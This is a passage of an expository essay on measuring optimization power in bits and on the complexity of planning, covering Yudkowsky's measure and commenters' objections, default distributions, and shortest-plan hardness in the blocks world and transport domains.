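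Readers raised similar examples in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. One compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify. Producing either one scores 9,999,999 bits but takes only a few lines of code. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. This task is much harder, but it scores lower because many more outputs qualify. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads. Even if it vaporized the coin and then used the energy of a whole star to check that the coin was gone, it would score only about 1 bit.

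Yudkowsky replied to the first reader that the task with identical digits seems easy only because people see the short program at once. For a searcher that tried random outputs and learned only whether each one succeeded, that task would be harder than the music. He thinks the human sense of what is impressive is more complicated and should be built from the simpler measure. The reply is right about random search, which needs about 2ᵇ attempts to hit a target of *b* bits. But planners use descriptions of the world, so the target's size doesn't determine how long they take.

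The score also depends on how likely each outcome is without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The figures above treat all states as equally likely. If the default is to do nothing, the counter stays at zero, so the score for setting its top bit is infinite. Only one action is ever possible, so if the default is to take random possible actions with no limit on the number of steps, the counter always sets the bit eventually and the score is 0.

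Yudkowsky also considers measuring the plan against all possible plans instead of measuring the outcome. Only one of the possible sequences of 536,870,912 counter operators works, which gives about 2.6 billion bits. For 20 switches that all have to change, 20! of the 20²⁰ sequences of 20 actions work, which gives about 25 bits. The counter now scores far higher than the switches, although a program that always takes the only possible action would solve it without searching.

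One way to account for the resources a searcher uses is to divide its optimization power by them. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he treats power and efficiency as separate. In the comments on a 2012 repost by MinibearRex, Richard Kennaway asked whether the measure should be bits per second, then objected to his own suggestion that speeding up a desk calculator a billion times would not make it intelligent. Dividing also gives every planner a low score on the counter, where even a perfect one gets one bit for half a billion actions. The ratio is useful for comparing two searchers on the same task, but not for comparing tasks.

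A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* argued that the measure implicitly accounts for computation. This is true if there is a deadline. After an hour at one step per second, the counter has reached 3,600 and its top bit is still 0. Every possible state is at least as good as this one, so the score is 0 bits. Computation affects the score only by determining whether the agent reaches the goal in time.

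### Any plan or the best plan

Under Wentworth's definition, a searcher has to find a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it, not the best plan. Whether the plan must be the best one can matter more than the choice of goal language. In the blocks world, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. If blocks already in their final place stay there, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because every other block has to move at least once.

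Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau (1992) show in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. They trace the difficulty to *deadlocks* rather than to actions that undo earlier achievements. Suppose block *a* is on *b* and block *c* is on *d*, and the goal is to have *a* on *d* and *c* on *b*. Neither block can move to its place until the other has left, so one of them has to go to the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, putting one block on the table may resolve several at once, and it is hard to find the smallest set of blocks that resolves them all. Without deadlocks, a simple hill-climbing method finds a shortest plan. In *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991), Gupta and Nau note that the problem is NP-hard even if the goal specifies the position of every block.

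The general theory doesn't show this difference, because for unrestricted STRIPS both problems are PSPACE-complete. Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, therefore examines individual domains from planning competitions. For each, he asks whether a task has any plan and whether it has one with at most a given number of steps. In many transport tasks, as in the blocks world, finding some plan is easy but finding a shortest one is hard. A van with unlimited fuel can deliver parcels one at a time, but making the fewest trips means combining deliveries. If the van must visit every place exactly once, finding its route is the Hamiltonian path problem.

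A limit on resources can make finding any plan as hard as finding a short one. If a van has fuel for only *k* trips, every working plan must be short. *On the Complexity of Planning* recommends varying one feature at a time to find such sources of hardness. It gives the hypothetical example of a Pac-Man game in which planning is easy with one ghost but NP-complete with several, which would identify the number of ghosts as a cause.

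Measured in bits, the shortest plan may score no higher than one that is easy to find. Nine blocks can stand in 4,596,553 arrangements, so reaching one particular arrangement scores 22.1 bits. A plan that unstacks everything first gets the full score in at most 18 moves. The shortest plan scores the same if the owner cares only about the final arrangement. If the owner also cares about the number of moves, finding the shortest plan, which is NP-hard, reduces that number by at most half.

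### Accepting a goal and achieving it

A searcher can accept more goals without achieving fewer. Suppose a program works well but handles only reachability goals. A broader searcher can run this program on every reachability goal, and for other goals it can run a general LTLf algorithm until a time limit and then return "unknown". It achieves everything the narrow program does, because recognizing a reachability goal takes almost no time. The theorem at the start rules out a fast searcher that answers correctly for every goal, but that is no reason to refuse a goal without trying it.

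Accepting a goal adds to a searcher's optimization power only if the searcher achieves it. When a goal is either met or missed, every outcome is at least as good as a miss, so a miss scores 0 bits. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested measuring an optimizer's power as an average over a class of problems. Over 100 goals worth 20 bits each, a searcher that accepts ten and achieves all ten averages 2 bits, and so does one that accepts all 100 and achieves the same ten. If the second searcher achieves 30, it averages 6 bits. The size of the goal language therefore limits how powerful a searcher can be, but doesn't show how powerful it is.

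A searcher scores nothing in the averages for proving that no plan exists, although the user learns from the proof that the goal has to change. The averages also leave out how quickly a searcher fails. A narrow searcher rejects an unsupported goal within the first second, so the user can try another method, whereas a broad one may use its whole time limit before it returns "unknown".
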